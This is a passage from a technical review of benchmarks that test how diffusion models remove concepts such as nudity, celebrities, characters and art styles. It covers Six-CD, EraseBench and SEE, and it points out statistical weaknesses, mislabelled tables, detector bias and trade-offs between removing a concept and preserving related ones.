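Weak prompts make it hard to tell methods apart. Suppose one method prevents half of the unwanted images and another prevents 60%. The base model produces 200 unwanted images in 1,000 from prompts with an effectiveness of 1/5, and the two unlearned models produce 100 and 80. The difference is two percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3, so it could easily be due to chance. If the prompts have an effectiveness of 9/10, the counts are 900, 450 and 360. The difference is then nine points, with a standard error of 2.2, and the test takes the same amount of computing.

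Recent results on I2P have this problem. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports that NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts in Stable Diffusion v1.4's images for all 4,703 prompts, and takes this as confirmation that I2P reliably triggers nudity. But even if each prompt produced only one image and every detection came from a different image, fewer than one prompt in seven would have triggered a detection. The strongest earlier methods in that comparison leave 18 to 23 detections and the paper's own method leaves 15, so a few images decide their ranking. Some researchers waste fewer prompts by using only part of I2P. *ScaleErasure* (2026), for instance, runs only the 931 prompts that I2P labels as sexual, but its scores can't be compared with scores on the full set.

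Ineffective prompts also distort comparisons between categories. A prompt that names a celebrity nearly always produces that celebrity, but a typical I2P prompt seldom produces nudity. A developer who compares raw detection rates may conclude that nudity is nearly solved and focus on other categories.

Six-CD addresses this with two filtered subsets, harm-EF and nudity-EF, which keep only prompts with an effectiveness of 4/5 or 5/5. They contain 991 of the 6,326 harm prompts and 1,539 of the 4,518 nudity prompts. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of effectiveness, so some prompts passed the filter by luck. Every harm-EF prompt produced a flagged image at least 80% of the time during selection, but the base model's rate on the subset was 76.8% in later experiments.

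To check that the subsets give the same answer as the full sets, Ren and colleagues computed the share of unwanted images that each method removes,

p = 1 − n_after ÷ n_before

where the two counts are the unwanted images before and after unlearning. Across nine methods, the correlation between full set and subset was 0.977 for harm and 0.984 for nudity.

The table behind these correlations is mislabeled. It presents its figures as the share of a concept removed, but they make sense only as the share that remains. On harm-EF, it lists SPM at 99.9% and SEGA at 22.9%. Yet the detection rates in *Six-CD*'s supplement show that SPM had no effect on harm (76.9% of images flagged, against 76.8% before), while SEGA reduced it most (to 16.9%). Dividing the rate after unlearning by the rate before gives 22% for SEGA and 66% for ESD, which the table lists at 67.3%. A reader who trusts the label will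 rank the methods in reverse order. One entry, SLD on nudity-EF, fits neither reading. The table gives 16.3%, but the detection rates imply that about 51% of the nudity remained.

The mislabelling does not affect the correlations, which are the same for shares removed and shares remaining. They overstate the agreement, though, partly because the full sets include the filtered prompts, which produce a large part of the unwanted images there. Three of the nine methods also remove almost nothing on either version, which raises the correlation. The methods rank in almost the same order on harm in both versions, but the levels differ. A negative prompt leaves 40.9% of harmful images on the full set and 56.7% on the subset, and for nudity SEGA leaves 38.8% and 58.4%. The subsets are therefore good for ranking methods but poor for estimating how much unsafe content ordinary prompts would still produce.

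### Removing one concept at a time

The ten methods are seven from earlier in this report (ESD, SPM, FMN, UCE, MACE, SLD and SEGA), the plain negative prompt (NEG), SDD and EMCID. SDD fine-tunes the model by a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own predictions. EMCID is designed to edit many concepts at once. For each specific category, the team picked five concepts at random, made a separate unlearned model for each and averaged the results. It used the methods' official code and recommended settings where these existed, and tuned the rest itself.

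The table shows the percentage of images in which the judge still detects the target, except for art styles, where it shows the CLIP score between the image and the style's name. Lower is better for both measures. The errors come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results and measuring how much the score varies.

| Method | Harm | Nudity | Celebrity | Character | Object | Art style |
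|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.8 ± 1.7 | 81.0 ± 1.3 | 94.1 ± 0.1 | 97.0 ± 0.9 | 93.4 ± 1.3 | 0.314 ± 0.001 |
| NEG | 45.5 ± 2.0 | 20.8 ± 1.3 | 24.2 ± 2.2 | 17.6 ± 2.0 | 45.0 ± 2.6 | 0.276 ± 0.002 |
| ESD | 50.7 ± 2.0 | 12.0 ± 1.1 | 2.2 ± 0.8 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 1.4 | 0.224 ± 0.003 |
| SPM | 76.9 ± 1.7 | 80.3 ± 1.3 | 3.6 ± 1.0 | 11.6 ± 1.6 | 50.3 ± 2.6 | 0.306 ± 0.001 |
| SDD | 20.2 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 0.6 | 25.5 ± 2.2 | 4.1 ± 1.0 | 17.4 ± 2.0 | 0.279 ± 0.002 |
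| FMN | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 79.9 ± 1.3 | 30.6 ± 2.4 | 13.9 ± 1.8 | 70.3 ± 2.4 | 0.283 ± 0.002 |
| UCE | 53.6 ± 2.0 | 10.5 ± 1.0 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 2.0 ± 0.7 | 9.8 ± 1.5 | 0.249 ± 0.002 |
| MACE | 27.1 ± 1.9 | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 2.5 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 7.2 ± 1.3 | 0.267 ± 0.002 |
| EMCID | 76.9 ± 1.7 | 80.6 ± 1.3 | 34.0 ± 2.4 | 29.4 ± 2.4 | 62.0 ± 2.5 | 0.314 ± 0.001 |
| SLD | 31.4 ± 1.9 | 41.7 ± 1.6 | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 8.2 ± 1.4 | 8.6 ± 1.4 | 0.228 ± 0.002 |
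| SEGA | 16.9 ± 1.5 | 53.6 ± 1.6 | 87.3 ± 1.7 | 92.9 ± 1.3 | 88.9 ± 1.6 | 0.311 ± 0.001 |

The paper's main text states in one place that these experiments use the filtered subsets, but in another that this test uses all the harm and nudity prompts. The base model's rates of 77% and 81% are far too high for the full sets, so the numbers must come from the subsets.

Ren and colleagues conclude that general concepts are harder to remove than specific ones. ESD, UCE, SLD and MACE all bring celebrities, characters and objects below 10%, but no method comes close to that on both of the general categories, harm and nudity. MACE and SDD do best on the two together but still leave 27.1% and 20.2% of images harmful, respectively. Excluding art styles, eight of the ten methods do worst on either harm or nudity. SPM and EMCID have no measurable effect on either, and FMN has very little.

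The text illustrates this with ESD and MACE, which "still have around 55% harmful images detected". The actual rates are 50.7% for ESD and 27.1% for MACE, which is among the better methods on harm. MACE is probably a mistake for UCE, whose rate is 53.6%.

The paper suggests that general concepts are harder to remove because harmful prompts are too varied and too indirect. A method like ESD receives a few words that describe the unwanted content, and no short list covers every way of asking for violence. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) offers some support. It reports that the nude images an undefended model generates from I2P's sexual prompts consistently look like classical paintings, which suggests that the prompts bring out nudity through references to style and rarely through explicit words.

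SEGA is an exception to this pattern. It leaves fewer harmful images than any other method but barely removes celebrities, characters or objects. SDD also does slightly worse on celebrities than on harm. How hard a concept is to remove therefore seems to depend partly on the method, and a different choice of ten methods might have weakened the conclusion.

The same doubt applies to a second conclusion, that a method's success carries over within the general group and within the specific group but less well between them. The evidence is correlations across the ten methods: 0.65 between harm and nudity, at least 0.59 between any two specific categories, and 0.94 between celebrities and characters. With only ten methods, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.91. The 0.94 depends heavily on SEGA, which fails on both categories, and drops to 0.73 without it.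 Calculated from the table above, the correlation between nudity and objects is 0.76, higher than the one between nudity and harm. The data therefore give little support for grouping nudity with harm, although it is sensible to test both groups.

If the bootstrap errors for the specific categories are standard errors, they are close to what about 370 independent images would give. That suggests they reflect only random variation between seeds, not the choice of five celebrities or objects. The choice of target can matter a good deal, as the per-object results on UnlearnCanvas showed. MACE's bootstrap error of zero on characters is an artefact, because resampling a set of results with no failures always gives zero. With 370 images, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.8%.

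Strong removal of nudity also reduced image quality. After nudity removal, MACE and SDD, which leave under 4% of images nude, had clearly worse FIDs than the other methods. The methods that work at generation time had high FIDs for both nudity and characters.

### Removing up to 100 concepts at once

A company with a list of banned characters needs one model that avoids all of them. Six-CD tests the removal of multiple concepts from one model using celebrities and characters. It leaves out FMN because that method needs a collection of images for each concept.

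A negative prompt and SLD both work well on a single character, but with more than 50 concepts they lower the detection rate by at most 20%. Both have to put every name into one piece of text, and a long list exceeds the text encoder's limit. SEGA avoids this by processing each concept separately, but it needs 170 seconds to generate one image when removing 50 concepts, and it ran out of memory on the test GPU with 100.

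Closed-form methods did best on both celebrities and characters. The supplement to *Six-CD* repeats part of the test on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with one and with 100 copyrighted characters. The figures are the percentage of images in which the classifier still detects the character.

| Method | 1 character removed | 100 characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| NEG | 20.9 | 81.1 |
| SLD | 8.2 | 75.3 |
| UCE | 1.4 | 0.8 |

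UCE's rate falls slightly as the list grows, but a model that had lost the ability to draw people in general would get the same result. The tests for damage support this explanation. The team removed one, ten or 50 celebrities and checked whether the model could still draw 44 others not on the list. After one removal, every method except ESD kept the other faces well. After ten, ESD and UCE had lost many of them. After 50, only EMCID, NEG and SLD still did well, but NEG and SLD hardly remove anything from a list that long, and EMCID removes less than the remaining methods. No method both removed the 50 and kept the 44. Image quality, measured by FID, also suffered. With 100 concepts removed, only EMCID and SPM kept the quality of the base model, and UCE's FID rose sharply.

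UCE's retention on UnlearnCanvas also collapsed after two successive style removals. On Six-CD, however, UCE handles the whole list in a single calculation, so the damage does not depend on repeated editing.

Training time also limits which methods are practical for a long list.

| Method | Training for 1 concept | Training for 100 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9 seconds | 48 seconds |
| EMCID | 1.2 minutes | 1 hour 53 minutes |
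| MACE | 1.8 minutes | 1 hour 4 minutes |
| ESD | 1 hour 9 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| SDD | 1 hour 37 minutes | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| SPM | 2 hours 33 minutes | 254 hours |

ESD and SDD take the same time for one concept as for 100 because they put all the concept names into one training run. SPM, which trains an adapter for each concept, took 254 hours. MACE needed a larger GPU than the others for the 100-concept run.

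Six-CD has 94 celebrities, too few for the test that the MACE paper introduced, in which one model must lose 100 people and keep 100 others. *UnHype* (2026) follows that protocol, with five prompt templates for each name and the same GIPHY detector to check the images. The longer list of people to keep makes the test more likely to detect damage to faces that resemble a removed one.

### Does the rest of the prompt survive?

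Most tests of retention use prompts unrelated to the target. However, users may mention a removed concept without knowing it is off limits, and they would still want the rest of their picture. Ren and colleagues give the example of a prompt for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake at night. After SDD removed Iron Man, the fireworks disappeared as well.

Six-CD's in-prompt CLIP score measures this kind of loss. It uses the Dual-Version Dataset, which contains each prompt twice, once with the unwanted concept and once without. For "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger", the benign version is "eating a burger". The unlearned model generates an image from the full prompt, and the in-prompt score is the CLIP score between that image and the benign text. A high score means that the image still shows someone eating a burger, whether or not it is Mickey Mouse. ChatGPT wrote the templates for the specific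 categories. For harm and nudity, Six-CD uses existing prompts with the unwanted parts deleted by hand. The ordinary CLIP score, which Six-CD calls the out-prompt score, uses harmless prompts from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

To test whether the new score agrees with human judgement, *Six-CD* showed 15 people 50 pairs of images. Two different unlearning methods generated the images in each pair from the same full prompt, and the raters chose the one that better matched the benign text. Raters chose the image with the higher CLIP score in 86.86% of comparisons. Agreement rose to 91.24% for pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.025 and to 95.24% for differences above 0.03.

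The result supports using the score to compare methods on the same prompt, with two reservations. First, 15 people rating 50 pairs each makes 750 comparisons, and no whole number out of 750 gives 86.86% (651 gives 86.80% and 652 gives 86.93%), so either some answers are missing or the figure contains an error. Second, all the raters saw the same 50 pairs, so if they mostly agreed with one another, the standard error would be nearly five points, about four times as large as for 750 independent comparisons.

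On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the in-prompt score is lower than the out-prompt score for every method and every category. Ren and colleagues conclude that unlearning does more harm to the benign part of a prompt containing an unwanted concept than to a wholly benign prompt. Because the two scores use different prompts, they also calculated the out-prompt score from the benign versions in their own dataset, and the gap remained in almost all cases.

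Even with that control, the gap between the two scores can appear without any unlearning. The untouched base model should also score lower on the in-prompt test, because its image of Mickey Mouse with a burger contains a large mouse that the benign text does not mention. The supplement has a similar case on DPO-Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion tuned to people's preferences. EMCID left nudity almost unchanged there, with a detection rate of 89.4% against 89.6% for the unedited model, yet it scored 0.3320 out-prompt and 0.2929 in-prompt for nudity, a gap of 0.039. SDD, which cut nudity to 8.3% on the same model, scored 0.3190 and 0.2625, a gap of 0.057. EMCID's gap is therefore more than two thirds the size of SDD's, although EMCID removed almost no nudity. A fairer measure of the damage would be how far a method's in-prompt score falls below the base model's on the same prompts.

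Comparisons between methods are more reliable. MACE lost the most on both scores. To remove a celebrity or an object, MACE uses a segmentation model to find the area of the image that contains the concept and then optimises that area. The researchers suspect that it neglects the rest of the image. They point out that MACE scored well on art styles, for which they ran it without segmentation because a style fills the whole image. This is some evidence for their explanation, though styles also differ from people and objects in other ways.

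Neither score would easily detect a model that suppresses harmless uses of a word. *UnHype* reports such failures in its own unlearned model, which partly suppressed the make-up in "a nude color lipstick on a marble countertop" and the animal in "a naked mole rat in a burrow". The Dual-Version Dataset deletes the unwanted words from its benign prompts, so none of them use "nude" or "naked" in a harmless sense.

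### One detector to choose the prompts and score the images

Six-CD uses NudeNet both to select the prompts in nudity-EF and to judge whether an unlearned model has failed on them. If NudeNet regularly mistakes a certain kind of harmless image for nudity, prompts for such images score as highly effective and pass the filter, and an unlearned model that still generates those images counts as a failure. Prompts whose nudity NudeNet misses never enter the test. Six-CD uses Q16 in the same two ways for harm.

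*TEA* (2026) shows that the problem is real. It scored the same images with both NudeNet and LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that judges whether an image is safe. FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, made the images using prompts from MMA-Diffusion, one of Six-CD's four sources. NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images and LlavaGuard 11.50%. After unlearning, the rates were 12.20% and 0.30%. The images NudeNet still flagged show clothed people, with detections on shoulders, midriffs and upper chests.

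*VisualErase* (2026) finds the same bias using a different rule, which counts an image only if it shows recognisable explicit anatomy. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images in which this rule found no such anatomy. However, the rule can undercount. It raised no false alarms on a labelled check set but missed four of 19 explicit images. LlavaGuard may also undercount, so the true rate for the FLUX images is probably between 11.50% and 67.90%.

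The threshold at which NudeNet counts a detection adds to the uncertainty. *VisualErase* uses 0.45, *ScaleErasure* and *SafeDiffusion-R1* use 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to offset the false positives. NudeNet rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable. Six-CD applies the same detector to every method, so large differences, such as 3.7% for MACE against 80.3% for SPM, are reliable, but the exact level of nudity that remains is much less certain.

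Six-CD has no detector for art styles. It uses the CLIP score between an image and the name of a style, with no threshold below which the style counts as removed. ESD's score of 0.224 is the lowest in the table, but a picture of nothing in particular would also score low against "Van Gogh", so the score cannot distinguish removing a style from losing the image's content. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. To put styles on the same axis as the other categories, they rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the lowest and highest scores come from the models being compared, the best method gets a 0 however much of the style remains.

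Six-CD also runs no attacks on the unlearned models. The prompts from MMA-Diffusion are adversarial, but other researchers wrote them before these models existed, and nobody adapted them to any of the ten methods. A low detection rate on Six-CD means that a method withstands a fixed list of difficult prompts. A harder test would be to keep rewording a prompt until the unwanted image returns. MACE's 0% on characters comes from four fixed templates that include the character's name.

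## EraseBench and SEE: damage to related concepts

An unlearning method can badly damage the concepts closest to its target and still get a high average score for retention. *Erasing More Than Intended* removed "cat" from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with Receler, a method that adds small "eraser" layers to the U-Net and trains them against adversarial prompts. The share of images in which a classifier recognised the right subject fell from 94% to 12% for lynxes, from 100% to 27% for tigers and from 84% to 15% for panthers, but stayed at 100% for hot air balloons and houses. If a test combined those three animals with 97 unrelated concepts that stayed at 100%, average retention would fall only from 99.8% to 97.5%.

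UnlearnCanvas's in-domain score averages over all the remaining objects or styles in the same way, and Six-CD tests for harm to lookalikes only among celebrities. Two suites from 2025, EraseBench and SEE, test for this damage directly.

### How EraseBench chooses its concepts

EraseBench is the suite that *Erasing More Than Intended* introduced. It covers over 100 concepts. Each target comes with other names or descriptions for the same thing, which should disappear with it, and with related concepts, which should survive. The abstract speaks of visually similar, binomial and semantically related concepts, and the experiments divide these into four groups:

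- Visually similar objects. If the target is "cat", then "kitten" and "tabby" should go and "tiger" and "cheetah" should stay. All ten targets are animals.
- Similar artists. Each of 15 painters comes with two others who painted in a similar way, such as Cézanne and Bernard for Van Gogh. In place of a second name, the prompts describe the painter's style without naming him.
- Binomial pairs, meaning words that people habitually say together, such as sun and moon, lock and key, or cup and saucer.
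- Subset and superset. The name is misleading, because the listed concepts are mostly siblings within a larger class. Goldfish comes with guppy and clownfish, and latte with espresso.

To find many of the related concepts, the researchers gave a language model a target and asked for four concepts "semantically entangled" with it and three paraphrases, with "cat" as a worked example. They also used ImageNet's class hierarchy and took the painters from WikiArt. People then checked the lists and dropped concepts that existing models drew badly. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote more than ten prompts per concept, from two words to a full scene, and the researchers generated ten images for each prompt.

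*EraseBench: Understanding the Ripple Effects of Concept Erasure Techniques* appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and advertised more than 1,000 prompts. In October 2025 it was published at ICCV, a computer vision conference, as *Erasing More Than Intended*, a title that emphasizes the harm over the benchmark. The new abstract does not give the number of prompts, but ten for each of 100 concepts still makes 1,000. The abstract calls the methods' suitability for deployment uncertain, while the body of the paper says the unlearned models are not ready.

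### Results for each kind of relation

The researchers tested ESD, UCE, Receler, MACE and AdvUnlearn. Where a method needs a replacement for the target, they used the empty prompt. They then classified the images with CLIP and measured accuracy separately for the target, its paraphrases and the related concepts. Lower is better for the first two, and higher is better for related concepts. The table shows accuracy on related concepts, in percent, for the three methods that removed their targets most thoroughly.

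| Group | Before removal | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 85.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| Similar artists | 69.0 | 22.8 | 49.2 | 27.4 |
| Subset and superset | 92.1 | 36.7 | 66.9 | 60.1 |
| Binomial pairs | 88.5 | 57.5 | 70.7 | 64.6 |

The relative damage is largest for artists. After Receler removes one painter, the model produces a recognisable version of a similar painter about a third as often as before. Among the binomial pairs, a lock and a key look nothing alike, but removing "lock" still cut the accuracy for "key" from 98% to 30% with Receler and to 50% with MACE. Erasing a word therefore seems to do some damage to words that often appear in the same captions.

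UCE keeps related concepts best, at 82.7% for objects, 61.0% for artists and 86.1% for pairs. Much of that comes from doing less. UCE left the target recognisable in 41.8% of the object images and the paraphrases in 68.3%. To weigh the three accuracies together, the researchers take a harmonic mean, which one bad component drags down sharply:

HM = 3 ÷ [1/(100 − target) + 1/(100 − paraphrases) + 1/related]

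| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Subset and superset | Binomial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 16.0 | 29.3 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| ESD | 61.7 | 47.7 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| UCE | 49.3 | 60.0 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Receler | 77.6 | 41.0 | 59.7 | 75.0 |
| MACE | 69.8 | 61.7 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.9 | 46.8 | 71.9 | 74.4 |

(The paper reports 47.75 for AdvUnlearn on artists, but the three accuracies it lists give 46.75.) Receler ranks first on objects and last on artists. UCE ranks last on objects and first on pairs. MACE never ranks below third. A single overall average would have shown this, but it would have hidden how badly Receler does on artists. On a smaller set of sensitive concepts, such as guns, nudity and religious symbols, the team compared only UCE, AdvUnlearn and Receler. UCE scored highest on two of the three groups.

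Results vary widely between targets in the same group. UCE does the least damage on average, but after it removed "goat", accuracy on sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while AdvUnlearn kept it at 95%. After AdvUnlearn removed "cat", kittens were still recognisable in 87% of images. *Erasing More Than Intended* also reports some puzzling baselines in its supplement. The classifier, CLIP, recognised "goat" in only 37% of the intact model's goat images and "seal" in 53% of its seal images, yet it recognised "seal" in 67% to 74% after ESD, UCE or MACE had removed that concept. Unlearning is very unlikely to have improved the model's seals, so CLIP was probably switching between close labels such as "seal" and "fur seal". If so, part of the measured damage to related concepts may also be label confusion.

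### Distortion, and what people saw

A model can draw the right animal badly, so EraseBench also scores images with RAHF, a model trained on human ratings of generated images. RAHF gives one score for visible flaws and one for beauty, and higher is better on both. After "cat" was removed, the flaw score for related concepts fell from 87.7 to between 72.4 and 74.6 for UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn. UCE therefore distorts related concepts about as much as the other two methods, even when CLIP still recognises them. The beauty score is less sensitive, and rose slightly for all three methods after "lock" was removed. EraseBench does not use RAHF on painters, because RAHF was not trained to judge artistic style.

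The other score, Gecko, has a language model turn each prompt into questions and then answer them from the image. On 6,246 image and prompt pairs for four targets, the share of correct answers for non-target concepts fell from 77.6% by 3.4 points with UCE, 9.8 with MACE and 9.0 with AdvUnlearn. These drops look small beside the CLIP results because many questions concern the background. If a prompt asks for a tiger on a rock under a blue sky and the tiger is missing, the image still scores for the rock and the sky. On questions about whether the requested object was present, for visually similar concepts, the share of correct answers fell from 89.0% to 67.1% with MACE.

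Eleven people from the researchers' own institution then compared 50 pairs of images of non-target concepts, one from the intact model and one from the UCE model. They preferred the originals for quality and lack of distortion but were close to neutral on how well the images matched the prompt. Nine others judged AdvUnlearn and mostly preferred the originals on all three. These ratings support the direction of the automatic scores but give little evidence about the size of the damage, since raters only compared edited models with the original, never one method with another.

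To protect concepts related to "cat" while a method removed it, the researchers added tiger, panther and similar animals, one at a time, to the list of concepts to keep. Images of related animals improved, though some distortion remained, and the model gradually began generating cats again. Adding unrelated concepts such as house and boat did not help. Removing a target together with its paraphrases worked better than removing the target alone, raising the average flaw score for visually similar concepts from 71.9 to 78.3.

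### SEE: a tree of objects and attributes

EraseBench mostly tests whether unlearning removes too much. SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), introduced by Saha, Saha and colleagues in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), also tests whether unlearning removes enough. SEE groups 79 everyday objects from COCO under 11 categories such as vehicle, food and furniture, and subdivides each object by size, colour and material. Each attribute has three options, and a prompt can leave any attribute out, so each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". That makes 5,056 prompts, with four images each.

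The tree determines which concepts should be erased and which should be preserved. If the target is "car", the erase set contains every version of a car, and the preserve set contains everything else in the suite. SEE measures three side effects: harm to neighbouring concepts, evasion (the model still generates the target when given a subtype or a more detailed prompt) and attribute leakage. To test for leakage, the evaluator prompts for the target with an attribute alongside another object, for example a blue couch and a potted plant, and checks whether the plant has turned blue.

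CLIP classifies the images, and three visual question-answering models (Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2) answer a question like "Is there a car in the image?" The four models usually agree to within three points, so the results do not depend on one detector. The table gives CLIP's percentages on Stable Diffusion v1.4. RECE is a closed-form method that extends UCE by searching for text vectors that still produce the target and removing those as well.

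| Method | Erase set (lower is better) | Preserve set (higher is better) | Attribute on the wrong object (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

Even the best method leaves the target visible in nearly a quarter of the images that should not contain it. The same edits lower scores on the preserve set by 25 to 39 points, with larger drops for concepts closer to the target. Saha and colleagues measure closeness by the similarity of two prompts' CLIP text vectors and by the number of attributes that differ between them. In one of their examples, a model can no longer draw a blue chair after "blue couch" is erased.

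The two suites' results differ on how far the harm spreads. EraseBench reports no harm to unrelated concepts, but it tests only a couple of easy ones, such as the house and the balloon. SEE's preserve set includes forks, handbags and everything else outside the target's branch, and an average loss of 35 points is hard to explain by damage to a few neighbours alone. SEE's prompts are also harder, since many ask for three attributes at once, and an unlearned model may fail on these before it fails on a plain house.

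Before unlearning, the model already leaked the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of cases, so the harm from unlearning is the increase of 17 to 26 percentage points. Some of that increase may be hard to avoid. When a model that has unlearned "bench" is given the prompt "a wooden bench and a bird", the word "wooden" still affects the image, and Saha and colleagues' attention maps link it to the bird.

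### "Vehicle" removed, cars intact

To test the removal of "vehicle", SEE uses the 512 prompts below it in its tree, 64 for each of COCO's eight kinds of vehicle, such as car, bus and bicycle. CLIP then classifies each generated image into one of 11 categories. It classified 95.7% of the images as "vehicle" before unlearning, 91.6% after MACE, the most effective of the six methods on this test, and 95.4% after RECE. The edited models no longer draw a vehicle when the prompt says "vehicle", but they still draw a bicycle when the prompt asks for one. Similarly, models with "food" removed still drew a large pizza.

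Models that had lost "vehicle" could still draw cars, which is unsurprising because the edits target the word "vehicle" and need not change the separate text vector for "car". More surprisingly, models that had lost "bird" could still draw a red bird. CLIP's text encoder lets earlier words influence later ones, so "bird" has a somewhat different vector after "red" than it does alone, and the edit may miss it for that reason.

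Evasion varies by category. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 66% on kitchen items and indoor objects, a much larger drop than on vehicles. Saha and colleagues write in their introduction that accuracy stays above 80% for every method in six of the 11 categories, but elsewhere they write eight. Their table supports seven, because three methods fall just below 80% on electronics.

The obvious fix is to remove all the subtypes too. For "couch" and "teddy bear", the team removed the 63 more detailed versions along with the plain name, either all at once or one after another. Removing them one after another worked much better. But that many successive edits could do other damage, given that most methods lost a large part of their retention after six successive style removals on UnlearnCanvas.

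Saha and colleagues write that their study covers only closed-form methods and excludes those based on fine-tuning. This cannot be right, since the study includes ESD, SPM and AdvUnlearn, which all train weights. The sentence is probably left over from a draft with fewer methods.

### Does overlap set a limit?

EraseBench calls the underlying problem concept entanglement. The model represents related concepts with shared components, so changing one disturbs the others. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (September 2026), Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue that this makes some damage unavoidable for any unlearning method.

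Take one cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through generation, and write Φ(p) for its average output on prompt p. The target's region R is the set of all Φ(p) for prompts that make the intact model draw the target. Other concepts have regions too. Widen every region by a small radius ρ, and define the entanglement coefficient as the share of the target's widened region that other concepts also occupy:

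κ = vol(R_target ∩ all other regions) ÷ vol(R_target)

κ ranges from 0, when no other concept overlaps the target, to 1, when other concepts cover it completely. ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the unlearned model still generates the target. γ is the average distance that Φ moves on prompts for other concepts, so γ = 0 means that unlearning did not change those concepts at this layer.

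The proof makes two assumptions. The first is smoothness: the probability of drawing a concept can change by at most L times the distance that Φ moves. The second is that a successful edit moves every point of the target's region by at least some distance Δ. For a prompt in that region, the probability of drawing the target must fall from 1 to ε or less, so smoothness gives

Δ ≥ (1 − ε) ÷ L

Other concepts share a fraction κ of the region, so, the argument goes, moving it drags them along by at least κΔ on average. Therefore

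γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) ÷ L

With ε = 0.05 and the paper's estimate of 0.174 for L, the target must move by at least 5.5 units. The paper's estimates of κ are 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle", so γ must be at least 4.4 and 1.5 respectively. If κ is above zero, ε and γ cannot both be zero.

There are two reasons to doubt that this bound limits benchmark results. Wang and colleagues estimated L by comparing different prompts in the intact model, whereas the proof compares the intact and edited models on the same prompt. Also, an edit that acts mainly on other layers could change the image while barely changing Φ, which would make L so large that the bound would be almost uninformative.

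Inferring damage to other concepts from κ also requires a regularity condition, which is given in the paper's appendix. κ is a share of the target's region, but γ averages equally over the prompts for every other concept. The paper lists 65 concepts, and "horse" has seven neighbours. If only those seven overlap with it, at most 7 in 64 of the non-target prompts, or 11%, need lie in the shared area, and the guaranteed average would be nearer 0.11Δ than 0.81Δ. Some damage would still be unavoidable, but it would no longer grow in proportion to κ.

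The last difficulty matters most for scoring. γ measures movement inside the network, and smoothness guarantees only that a small movement cannot change the picture much, not that a large movement will change it. An edited model could therefore shift its representation of donkeys and still draw good donkeys without contradicting the theorem.

### The evidence for a trade-off

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on the concepts dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. They scored removal on prompts that name the target, and recovery on indirect prompts that don't, such as a jockey at a racetrack for horse. Neighbour preservation is accuracy on related concepts, scaled so that the intact model scores 100. STEREO, one of the 13, finds text vectors that bring the target back and then suppresses the whole area around them. The table shows results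 for six of the methods.

| Method | Target removed (%) | Recovered by indirect prompts (%) | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

No method scored both above 90% on removal and above 80 on neighbours. TRUST and CPE, both designed to spare other concepts, came closest, with 94.2% and 76.4 for TRUST and 99.6% and 71.9 for CPE. But RECE matches STEREO on both direct and indirect removal and keeps three times as many neighbours. If some damage to neighbours is unavoidable, STEREO does far more than the minimum, and the geometry of the concepts doesn't explain the difference between these two methods. SEE's six methods show no neat trade-off between removal and retention either, since SPM is the worst at both.

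Damage rises with κ in these tests. STEREO's neighbour preservation falls at each step as κ increases from castle to dog. With five more targets and four methods, the trend is in the same direction but is not significant for any single method. The estimate of κ for castle is unstable, at 0.27 in the main setting, 0.77 at an earlier step of generation, and 0.72 on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers could not measure κ on FLUX, but ESD still cut neighbour preservation to between 36 and 41 on that model, while preservation of unrelated concepts stayed above 95.

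A more direct check divides κ by the distance each target's neighbours moved, but it takes κ and the distances from different layers, and the theorem requires the same layer for both. Under STEREO, castle's neighbours moved by 75.9 units and the animals' neighbours by 233 to 257, and the mismatched layers give almost the same ratio for all five targets, as the formula predicts. At the layer where the team measured the distances, κ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, and the ratio varies more than threefold.

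A benchmark should therefore neither require zero damage nor excuse damage because a theorem predicts some. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting removal and neighbour retention together, which is sound whether or not their bound holds. In some cases, the lowest realistic level of damage could also be measured. On UnlearnCanvas, for example, Cho and colleagues' retain-only model lost five points of accuracy on the other styles, so a method that loses no more than that does about as well as a model that never trained on the target styles.

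### Who decides what counts as related

These studies use different methods to separate concepts that should be erased from those that should stay. EraseBench uses a language model's suggestions, checked by humans. SEE uses COCO's categories, and Wang and colleagues use distances inside the model, measured among ten candidates they had picked for each target.

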